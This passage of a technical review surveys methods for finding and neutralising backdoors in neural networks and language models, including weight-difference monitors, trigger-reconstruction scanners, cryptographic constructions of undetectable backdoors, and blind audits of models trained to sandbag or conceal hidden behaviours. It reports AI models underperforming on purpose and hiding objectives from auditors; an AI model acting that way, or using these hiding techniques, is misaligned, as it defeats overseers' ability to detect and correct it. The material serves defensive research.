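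Language models may pose a similar problem. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that adding a trigger to a harmful request moves the model's activations close to those for harmless requests. The trigger therefore seems to produce activations that are common on ordinary text. Ranking units by inactivity might find the units that detect the trigger, but not the later units that produce the behaviour.

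Ranking units also misses silent directions that combine active units. In the earlier example with activations (1, 1), (3, 3) and (6, 6), both neurons are active, but the direction (1, −1) is silent because their activations are always equal.

### Driving single neurons and measuring amplification

Two later methods look for units that can strongly change the output, rather than units that are normally inactive. In artificial brain stimulation (ABS), which Yingqi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2019, a tester raises one neuron's output step by step on a few clean images and watches the class scores. If one class comes to dominate regardless of the image, the tester treats the neuron as suspicious and tries to construct an input pattern that activates it. ABS is an early example of searching by effect, but it tests only one neuron at a time.

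That restriction matters if a backdoor depends on many neurons. Suppose it fires when the activation's value along v reaches 5, and v has a coordinate of 0.1 for each of 100 neurons. Raising all 100 neurons by 0.5 is enough, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5. Raising only one neuron would require an increase of 50, which could disrupt the network in other ways. ABS can also raise false alarms, because a neuron near the output may legitimately favour one class.

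In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng and colleagues (2022) examined a network's channels without needing any images. A channel is a group of units that apply the same weights at every position in an image. The weights limit how much a channel can amplify a change in its input. For a single linear unit, the limit is the length of its weight vector, so weights of (0.3, 0.4) give 0.5 and weights of (3, 4) give 5. They found that this limit correlated strongly with how much a trigger changed the channel, and they removed the channels with the highest limits.

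However, the limit depends on the scale at which a network stores a signal, as does the effect of a unit push in the toy network. Rescaling the weights can therefore hide a channel without changing the network's function. Eggen and colleagues tested neither this method nor ABS, so their evaluation doesn't show how well either would work against backdoors on active directions.

### Comparing the weights with a clean base model

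Many models on public sites are fine-tuned versions of another public model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones isolates what fine-tuning changed, including changes that ordinary inputs never reveal. Suppose the difference for one matrix is

```
ΔW = | 0  3 |
     | 0  4 |
```

This matrix multiplies the input's second coordinate by 5 and writes the result along (0.6, 0.8). If that coordinate is 0 on all ordinary inputs, the two models behave identically on them. When the coordinate is 1, the matrix adds (3, 4) to the output. Computing the singular vectors of ΔW reveals both directions without testing any inputs: the input direction (0, 1), which activates the change, and the output direction (0.6, 0.8), which the change writes along.

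In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) applied this idea to language models. For each layer, they took the top 20 output directions from the changes to the attention output matrix and another 20 from the changes to the MLP's down-projection. They recorded the range of each direction's cosine similarity with the activations on ordinary conversations, then flagged any input whose similarity to any direction fell outside that direction's range.

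The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor processes more conversations. If n conversations come from the same distribution, the chance that the latest sets a new maximum along one direction is 1/n, as is the chance that it sets a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so the bound falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations.

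In eight of nine backdoor setups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered completions. In the ninth it flagged 67%, which Zhong and Raghunathan attribute to trigger words that were also common in the ordinary conversations. The false alarm rate stayed below 1% in all nine.

These rates apply to monitoring while the trigger is in use. Before deployment, an auditor has the suspicious directions but no triggered input with which to explain them. Steering the model along those directions can help. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology, steering recovered 77% of the original performance on a test of that knowledge.

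#### When no clean base exists

Zhong and Raghunathan also computed singular vectors from the fine-tuned weights alone. On five backdoored models, at a false-alarm rate of about 10%, these vectors flagged every triggered prompt in two models, 41% in a third, and only 6% to 7% in the other two, which is no better than chance. They suspect that noise from the models' random starting weights caused the poor results. The backdoor's small change is harder to detect in the full matrix, which also contains everything else the model has learned.

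A related model can partly replace the missing base. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, fine-tuned a public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect model's ordinary computation but not its hidden behavior. The researchers then scored new prompts by how far the two models' activations still differed.

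Two of their suspect models were among Zhong and Raghunathan's five, and for these they used a model from the same family instead of the true base model. Prompts with the trigger scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The triggers were arbitrary strings that an auditor wouldn't have. Without them, harmful requests scored highest, but two independently trained models may treat such requests differently for reasons unrelated to a trigger.

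The method is more useful when the trigger has a meaning. One backdoored model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter. The group of test prompts about Harry Potter ranked first out of 518, although its prompts didn't set off the backdoor. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so a generic collection might give weaker hints. For political censorship in a DeepSeek model, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant. The scores only rank prompts within one model, so they don't provide a false-alarm rate for clean models.

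Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't hide from the comparison without sacrificing the backdoor. In one of their tests, the attacker trained the Harry Potter model to stay close to its base model. The backdoor then worked on 48% of triggers instead of all of them, but the revealing group fell from 1st to 31st place, just outside the top 5%. Some attackers might accept a backdoor that works less often if it is harder to detect.

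### Features that several backdoors share

If different backdoors use the same internal features, a defender could plant a backdoor, learn the features from it, and then look for them elsewhere. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* tests the five shared features it found in Qwen3-8B on backdoors that were not used to select them. Suppressing one feature cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that makes the model misclassify sentiment and by 79% for one that makes it give unsafe advice. Adding another feature on clean prompts produced the wrong sentiment label 89% of the time.

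Detection was weaker. A classifier trained on the features of one jailbreak backdoor had an average AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 on other backdoors, depending on the model. The AUROC is the probability that a random triggered prompt scores higher than a random clean one. The study doesn't report a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with equal spread, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.81 would catch only about 14% of triggered prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

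The classifier detects triggered prompts rather than backdoored models, so it too depends on the trigger appearing in a prompt. It did little better than chance (0.52) on a backdoor that the researchers inserted by editing weights directly. The shared features also failed to control a model that had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel. Two features specific to Hebrew and Israel did control that behaviour, which suggests that the shared features belong to a common family of backdoors rather than to backdoors in general.

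### Reconstructing the trigger

A reconstructed trigger is more convincing evidence than a suspicious direction, because anyone can test it on the model and observe the result. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, reconstructs triggers for image classifiers. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign images of all kinds to that class. If nine classes each need a change to about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 9, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

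Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and works on most images. Eggen and colleagues used triggers that were faint patterns across the image, each designed for a single source class, which may be why the method missed all 16.

Language models have far too many possible inputs for a direct search of this kind. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrowed the search by exploiting memorisation. Their scanner, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents to a wider audience, has four steps:

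1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from their poisoned training data.
2. Collect the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Put each candidate string before a few ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to make the model pay little attention from the prompt to the string, become more certain of its next tokens, and depart from its usual answer.
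4. Test the ten best candidates for a large change in behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed sentence and 5 of 6 that insert insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. An approximate reconstruction of the trigger is often enough, because parts of a trigger can also activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, single tokens from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

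The scanner's first three steps assume no knowledge of the hidden behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner, but the last step uses one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so other behaviours would need their own scores. The scanner also requires the model to have memorised its poisoned data, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they had trained. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context instead of a fixed string.

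Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which the auditor knows the hidden behaviour but not what triggers it. They learned steering vectors that produce the behaviour, then compared these with sparse autoencoder features to infer the trigger's meaning. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Can a dictionary contain a direction that its data never activate?

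Auditors often describe activations with features from a sparse autoencoder, so they could miss a direction that the autoencoder hasn't learned. Training doesn't reward the autoencoder for learning a direction absent from its training data, and it turns the active features away from that direction. Suppose every training activation is a multiple of (1, 0), and one feature has the direction (0.8, 0.6). Its best reconstruction of (1, 0) is (0.64, 0.48), which has an error of 0.48 in the second component. Turning the feature to (1, 0) removes the error. If a trigger later produces (1, 3), the autoencoder returns (1, 0) and loses the 3.

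A feature that never becomes active gets no gradient during training and can keep its random starting direction. In a large space, that direction is unlikely to match a dormant one by luck. Among 65,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the best match to a given direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.07. A combination of many features could add up to the dormant direction, but the auditor would need to know which combination.

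Zhong and Raghunathan say that without a sizable share of backdoor examples in the training data, a backdoor feature is "by definition, non-existent". *LLM Forensics* tested this directly on an 8-billion-parameter model that switches to French or German when the prompt contains a trigger. The paper's autoencoders were trained without any triggers, but at layer 15 they still had features that could switch the model's language on clean prompts, 91% of the time for French and 93% for German. These directions are also active in ordinary multilingual text, so the autoencoders could learn them.

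Replacing the layer's activations with their reconstructions from these dictionaries, which were trained without triggers, lowered the rate at which the French trigger worked to 16% and the German one to 0%. With two comparable autoencoders whose training data included triggers, the rates after reconstruction were 82% and 92%. The trigger-free dictionaries therefore seem to lack something the backdoor needs, although differences in the autoencoders' settings may also have contributed.

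Some features at layer 15 still distinguished triggered tokens from others, with F1 scores (combining precision and recall) of up to 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. These features may respond to the trigger's unusual words without representing its role. The researchers also needed the triggers to identify them, and an auditor wouldn't have the triggers. At layer 26, the best score for French was 0.17, compared with 0.30 when triggers made up about 0.02% of the training data and 0.96 when they made up 1%.

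A sparse autoencoder from an untrusted source can itself contain a backdoor. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) altered only the part of an autoencoder that converts features back into activations. The feature strengths for any given activation stayed the same, but the reconstruction made an otherwise unmodified language model insert unrequested code. Auditors who run a model through a downloaded autoencoder therefore need to check the autoencoder too.

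### The methods compared

| Method | Access needed | Assumption | What it found | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Weights and clean data | The backdoor uses quiet units, or retraining can overwrite it | Removed most targeted backdoors in the original tests | Backdoors on active class directions |
| Artificial brain stimulation | Weights and a few clean inputs | One neuron can produce the behaviour | Suspect neurons, for checking with a reconstructed trigger | Can miss directions that combine many neurons |
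| Channel pruning | Weights only | Backdoor channels amplify their input unusually strongly | Removed backdoors from image classifiers without data | Rescaling the weights can hide a channel |
| Weight differences | Weights of the model and its base, plus ordinary traffic | Fine-tuning added the backdoor along a few leading directions | At least 93% of triggered completions in eight of nine set-ups, with under 1% false alarms | 67% in the ninth; chance level on two of five models without the base |
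| Activation matching | Weights of the model and a related one, plus ordinary prompts | Some test prompts resemble the trigger in meaning | The Harry Potter topic ranked first of 518 | Arbitrary strings; censorship in DeepSeek |
| Shared sparse features | An autoencoder and a known backdoor | New backdoors use the same features | Average AUROC of 0.60 to 0.81 | An edited-in backdoor; a learned association with a year |
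| Neural Cleanse | Weights and clean images | A small change sends most images to one class | Small triggers in image classifiers | Missed all 16 backdoors on active directions |
| Memorisation scanner | Model files only | The model memorised a fixed trigger, and a score exists for the behaviour | 41 of 47 backdoors, with no false alarms on 13 clean models | Can miss backdoors with little memorisation or context-dependent triggers |
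| Feature dictionary from ordinary text | Activations on that text | Ordinary text activates the direction | Features that switch the output language | Lost most of the trigger's effect at layer 15 |

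## Whether a search can be complete

When a search finds a dormant direction, anyone can confirm it by pushing activations along it. Showing that no dangerous direction remains is much harder, because an empty result is reassuring only if the search would have found such a direction. Most of the methods above assume something about the direction's origin, such as that a few neurons or a recent fine-tuning produced it, so an empty result is weak evidence against directions that don't fit the assumption.

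### Trying every direction

An auditor who assumes nothing has to try directions from all over the activation space. Suppose a trial covers every direction within 60 degrees of it, so that at least half the length of the push goes along the direction in question. On a circle, three trials are enough. On an ordinary sphere each trial covers a quarter of the surface, so the auditor needs at least four. In d dimensions, each trial covers a share of less than

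(sin 60°)^(d−1).

For 4,096 dimensions, the size of the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B, this share is about 10⁻²⁵⁶, so covering every direction takes at least about 10²⁵⁶ trials.

Structure can greatly reduce this number. If the output responded linearly to the activation, 4,096 pushes, one along each axis, would determine its response to every other push. For small pushes, the Jacobian gives the same information. Real networks are nonlinear, so MELBO starts with a random push and follows the gradient towards stronger effects, which works only if the gradient is nonzero.

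### A direction that gradients miss

Let h be the activation's value along one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and suppose that h stays between −1 and 1 on ordinary inputs. A later unit adds

10 · max(0, h − 5)

to the output. On ordinary inputs it adds nothing, and its gradient and all its higher derivatives are zero. A push of length 20 straight along the direction raises h from 0 to 20 and adds 150 to the output.

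A random push of length 20 typically changes h by only 20/√4096, or about 0.3. Even if h starts at 1, fewer than one such push in 10³⁷ raises it by the 4 needed to reach the threshold of 5. A gradient search that starts from a random push therefore almost always starts below the threshold, where this unit contributes nothing to the gradient. Restarting from another random push has the same problem. Random pushes of length 256 would cross the threshold about one time in six when h starts at 1, but they may disrupt the rest of the network.

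An auditor who can read the weights can easily find a dormant direction that depends on a single unit. The unit's input weights give the direction and its bias gives the threshold, so an auditor can compare every unit's threshold with the highest input it naturally receives. This comparison fails if the direction depends on many units that each look normal. Cryptographers have partly worked out how well an attacker can hide a direction from someone who reads all the weights.

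### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor as undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In the strongest version of this definition, the algorithm may examine all the weights and the training data.

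One of their constructions uses a network with a single hidden layer of m units. On input x, unit i computes ReLU(gᵢ·x), where the weights gᵢ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Training sets only a threshold τ and never changes these weights. The network assigns the input to the positive class if the average of the units' outputs exceeds τ.

The attacker changes only how the random weights are drawn:

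1. Choose a secret direction ν with k nonzero coordinates, where k is well below √d and d is the number of inputs.
2. Draw the weights so that their variance along ν is 1 + θ instead of 1.
3. To activate the backdoor, add λν to an input.

The extra variance makes the units respond more strongly to a push along ν. If a ReLU's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. For an ordinary input of length 1, σ is 1 and the average is 0.40. With θ = 1, λ = 2 and an input perpendicular to ν, σ becomes √(1 + 4 × 2) = 3 and the average rises to 1.20.

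The right baseline is again a random push of the same length, which makes the input longer and so raises σ to √5 and the average to 0.89. Since ordinary inputs all produce averages near 0.40, a useful threshold has to lie near that value, and a random push of length 2 would cross it too. The secret direction has a larger effect than a random one, but the attacker hardly needs it in this network. Its advantage would matter more if the network first rescaled every input to length 1, because the push along ν would then give an average of 0.54, while the random push would leave it at 0.40.

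The direction ν is hard to find, though easy to check once known. Suppose a network has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, and ν has 30 nonzero coordinates. The variance of the weights along ν is about 2, compared with about 1 in an honest network. Someone who doesn't know ν could look for the direction of greatest variance, but with this many weights, chance alone produces directions with a measured variance of about 4. There are also about 10⁵⁷ possible sets of 30 coordinates, too many to try them all.

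The proof turns any successful detector into an algorithm for sparse PCA detection, the problem of deciding whether random data have extra variance along some unknown sparse direction. This problem is presumed hard because the planted clique problem is presumed hard. In the planted clique problem, a random graph links each pair of n points with probability 1/2, and the task is to tell whether someone has also hidden a group of k points that are all linked to each other. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can do this when k is much smaller than √n.

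The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer whose random weights stay as they were drawn. It rules out every polynomial-time detector, but only if the assumption holds. Even then, it guarantees only that a detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the network grows, and it gives no figure for a network of a particular size. It also applies only to detectors that examine the model alone. An observer who sees the same input with and without the trigger can find the key by subtracting one from the other.

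#### Two other constructions

A second backdoor works in networks with random weights and cosine units. Its proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) implements this construction. The construction has a weakness similar to that of the ReLU version. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that an attacker without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

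A third construction can modify any classifier. It adds a check that treats part of the input as a digital signature and changes the answer when the signature is valid. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one input on which the original and modified classifiers differ, although the check is visible in the weights. An auditor who can edit activations can reveal the planted answer without such an input by setting the check's output to "valid". In this case, steering can expose behaviour that no feasible search over inputs can find and that, in practice, only the key holder can trigger with an input.

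### What is known about trained networks

Training correlates a network's weights in ways nobody can describe exactly, so there is no known distribution of backdoor-free weights to compare a suspect model with. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by adding Gaussian noise, which masks a sparse signal they plant in the fully connected layers of a trained image classifier. They prove that distinguishing this model from a harmless one with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection.

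On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded 93.5% of the time in ResNet-18 and more than 99% in two other networks, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three published detectors did little better than guessing across nine combinations of network and dataset.

Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy one, not with the original classifier. Choudhary and colleagues reply, in effect, that a fair detector shouldn't reject a harmless model just because its weights contain noise. But a cautious buyer might reject any model with unexplained noise, even if some of those models are harmless. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't show that the noise itself is undetectable.

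Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their own backdoors, which amplify class-separating directions, are undetectable. The original proof requires a random secret direction and independent Gaussian weights. Their direction comes from the boundary between two classes, so a detector could estimate it, and their weights come from training. They also have no rule for how strong the amplification can be before a test would detect it.

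Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger kind of undetectability, which holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. Their networks can be deep, but the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n whole-number inputs to m values, and the later layers may stretch or shrink distances only by limited factors. Whoever draws the matrix can plant a vector z that hardly changes the output when added to any input. A detector's advantage is at most of order √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. However, a large change along z has almost no effect, which makes z nearly the opposite of a dormant direction. The result therefore doesn't show that a potent direction can hide from an unlimited detector.

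### Do the hardness assumptions still hold?

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 doesn't invalidate the proof for the ReLU backdoor, which relies on the planted clique assumption instead. The hypothesis held that the hardest cases of the logic problem 3-SAT take exponential time, whereas the planted clique assumption is about random graphs and polynomial time.

Planted clique can be solved in about n^(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. Random graphs rarely contain a fully linked group of much more than 2 log₂ n points, which is about 20 for a graph of 1,000 points, so an algorithm can search for a slightly larger group. The search takes more than polynomial time but far less than exponential time, and cryptographers usually want a larger margin.

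*Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026) reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for groups much smaller than √n. Much of the evidence that none exists consists of proofs that particular families of algorithms fail, so a new kind of algorithm might still work. Even a fast algorithm for planted clique wouldn't necessarily detect the backdoor, because sparse PCA detection is at least as hard as planted clique and might be harder.

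The lattice assumptions behind both the cosine backdoor and the work of Bogdanov and colleagues look less settled. The news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI lists on its *Math* page a report of December 1, 2026 that Anthropic's unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in post-quantum cryptography, much of which relies on lattice problems. The listing doesn't establish that the flaws affect the lattice problems used in these proofs. A polynomial-time algorithm for all NP problems would break both the planted clique and lattice assumptions. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes rumours of unpublished discoveries, but these are no reason to treat P versus NP as settled.

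### Blind audits

The theorems concern an attacker who deliberately hides a backdoor. Blind audits measure how well auditors can find a model's hidden behaviour in practice when they aren't told what it is. These audits don't specifically target directions, but several let the auditors use activations.

#### The sandbagging games

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a red team gave a blue team five models. Two had been trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign. The blue team had the weights but didn't know how the red team had trained the models. It could compare them with a weaker model that it knew to be honest.

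In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use linear probes to detect deception. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three benign models, and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Cedar had learned to imitate the output probabilities of a weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. One of the benign models was a copy of the trusted model with extra layers that did nothing.

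The probes indicated deception in Cedar across many tests, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. They had also given false alarms on other models, because the red team had trained some of those models to overuse double negatives and repeat the answer options, which raised the probe scores.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a task raised Cedar's performance sharply, and the team raised its estimate of the probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. But the team classified only two of the five models correctly. The second sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises that used tools. Training on other tasks did not help, and the team ran out of time before it could train on those exercises. A later test showed that one demonstration would have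 raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points.

The researchers tried noise injection only after the game, when they knew the answers. Noise raised Cedar's accuracy by up to a quarter on two tests, but such gains didn't reliably indicate sandbagging. The method also needs many runs at different noise levels, which takes a lot of compute for long tasks. Sparse autoencoders found some suspicious features in the two sandbaggers, but the original model also had a prominent feature for refusing unethical requests, which the blue team might have taken as a sign of sandbagging.

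#### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested audits on a larger scale by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit these behaviours. The agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any were right.

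| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with an assistant model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same assistance | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply, with the same assistance | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without assistance | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
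| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't use the model's activations. One of them had the model write the user's side of a conversation. An agent used it on a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, and the model invented users who said they worked there. With this clue, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, whereas none of the tools that read or edit activations helped.

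Those internal tools did help in the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 out of 16, although two prompting tools reached 15. Steering towards honesty did harm because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

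In the hardest group, the models had learned from examples of the behaviour and had been penalised for confessing. The average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A stronger agent might do better, but real hidden behaviour might also be harder to find, since implanting a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results from implanted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally.

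At these detection rates, a clean audit is weak evidence that a model has no dangerous hidden behaviour. Suppose 10% of models have one and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of these behaviours, a model that passes still has a 4.5% chance of having one. If it finds 22%, the chance is 8%. Repeating the audit adds little if its tools miss the same behaviours each time.

#### Missed loyalties and false alarms

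Sheshadri and colleagues also recall a more successful audit from 2025, in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. Later results have been mixed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models trained to secretly favour a particular party. Five techniques that used only prompts and responses detected none of the loyalties, even when the auditors knew the condition that activated the behaviour. Detection rates rose modestly when the auditors also knew whom the model favoured.

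False alarms also limit what an audit can certify. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind auditor read 50 answers from ordinary Llama-70B, which had no planted quirk. When the prompt didn't allow the model to deny having a goal, the auditor correctly found no hidden quirk only 8% of the time. It usually reported a made-up goal, such as keeping users engaged. With two other prompts, it was right 49% and 53% of the time.

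### Training against internal pushes

If auditors can't find every dangerous direction, developers could try to make all of them harmless through latent adversarial training. For each training example, this method searches for the vector δ, of length at most ε, that most increases the loss when added to the activation. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss with δ added.

The earlier linear example shows how this could remove an unidentified dormant direction. Its second input was always 0, so the weight w₂ stayed at its starting value of 3. Suppose training now shifts that input by 1 or −1, equally often, while the target stays the same. The shift initially causes an error of 3, and with a step size of 0.1 on half the squared error, each step shrinks w₂ by about 10%. After 50 steps, w₂ is about 0.015. Random pushes of length 1 spread over 4,096 dimensions would take about 4,096 times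 as long, so searching for the worst push is worth the extra computation, even though ten gradient steps per search make training take roughly eleven times as much.

The method can still miss whatever its inner search misses. In the threshold example, no push shorter than 4 activates the unit. A limit of 20 would allow a push long enough to activate it, but a gradient search from a random start wouldn't find that push.

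A larger limit can also prevent the model from giving correct outputs on ordinary inputs. If two ordinary activations lie 6 apart and require different outputs, pushes of length 3 can move both to their midpoint, where no network can give the right output for each. The limit would therefore have to stay below 3, which is too small to reach the threshold unit.

In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, similar training stopped a text attack but not steering. Such training may therefore protect a model from people who can only send text, but not from people who can edit its activations.

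### Limiting activations to their natural range

A developer could instead clip activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. In the threshold example, replacing any h above 1 with 1 and any h below −1 with −1 keeps the unit inactive however large the push is. This works even if the developer doesn't know that the unit is dangerous, as long as they clip along the right direction.

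Clipping each neuron separately still allows combinations of values that ordinary inputs rarely produce. Suppose 100 neurons vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, and h is 0.1 times their sum. On ordinary inputs h rarely exceeds 2, because the positive and negative values mostly cancel. Setting all the neurons to 1 keeps each within its range but gives h = 10, well above the threshold. Liu and Chen's hardest planted pathways depended on such unusual combinations, and their detector, which also restricted each neuron to its natural range, often missed them.

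Limiting the activation's overall distance from the average doesn't solve this either. If each of 4,096 independent values has a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary activation is about 64 from the average, give or take 0.7. Moving one value ten standard deviations from its mean increases that distance only to about 64.8. A limit that allows nearly all ordinary activations would usually allow this one too.

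Clipping also affects ordinary inputs that the developer's sample didn't include. If the ranges come from 100,000 activations of 4,096 neurons, up to about 8% of new activations will have at least one value outside its range. Most of these corrections may be tiny, but some could suppress a rare feature that the model needs, like the one for the village mentioned earlier. Developers would have to measure how much performance a large model loses. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the limits.

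### Repair without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. The idea comes from older work on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the defender draws a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The chance that any of these three calls is wrong is at most 45%, so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer gives the right sum almost every time.

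The same trick works on a model if the true answers follow a suitable rule. Suppose the correct output is always 2x, but an attacker has made the model output 100 for x = 7. The defender can ask for the outputs at 3 and 4 and add them to get the correct answer, 6 + 8 = 14. Because the defender splits the input at random, the attacker could only block this by corrupting the outputs for many ordinary inputs, which a test would reveal.

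Goldwasser and colleagues give two kinds of guarantee:

- **Repair of a single prediction:** if the true answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, the defender can compute a safe answer for any chosen input from several queries to the model.
- **Repair of the whole model:** if the true labels are close to a function from a certain class, which includes shallow decision trees, the defender can produce a complete clean model.

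Both methods use only the model's outputs, so they work even against backdoors that nobody can detect from the weights. The repaired answers are accurate on average and nearly the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, but the proof doesn't guarantee the correct answer on every input.

This defence depends on an assumption about the task. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no such defence can work for every possible distribution of data, and they call their results preliminary evidence for real-world use. A chatbot's correct response to a question isn't a low-degree polynomial of the prompt, and there is no known way to split a question into random ones whose answers combine into the right response. The method is also useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model from scratch.

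Randomized smoothing, which averages the model's predictions over noisy copies of the input, needs less knowledge of the task. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that it protects against triggers much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and adding more noise to counter this makes the model less accurate. The attacker can also corrupt the predictions at every point near a chosen input, so that averaging them returns the corrupted answer. The repair methods avoid this problem because they query points drawn from the whole data distribution.

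Brief further training can also repair a model without first finding what is wrong with it. In the sandbagging games, one correct demonstration restored both sandbagging models to full performance on the task it came from. But this method requires a correct answer for each kind of task, and password-locked models may be unusually easy to unlock. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can add one layer to any network, with a proportional increase in size, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. A defender would at least notice that training had no effect.
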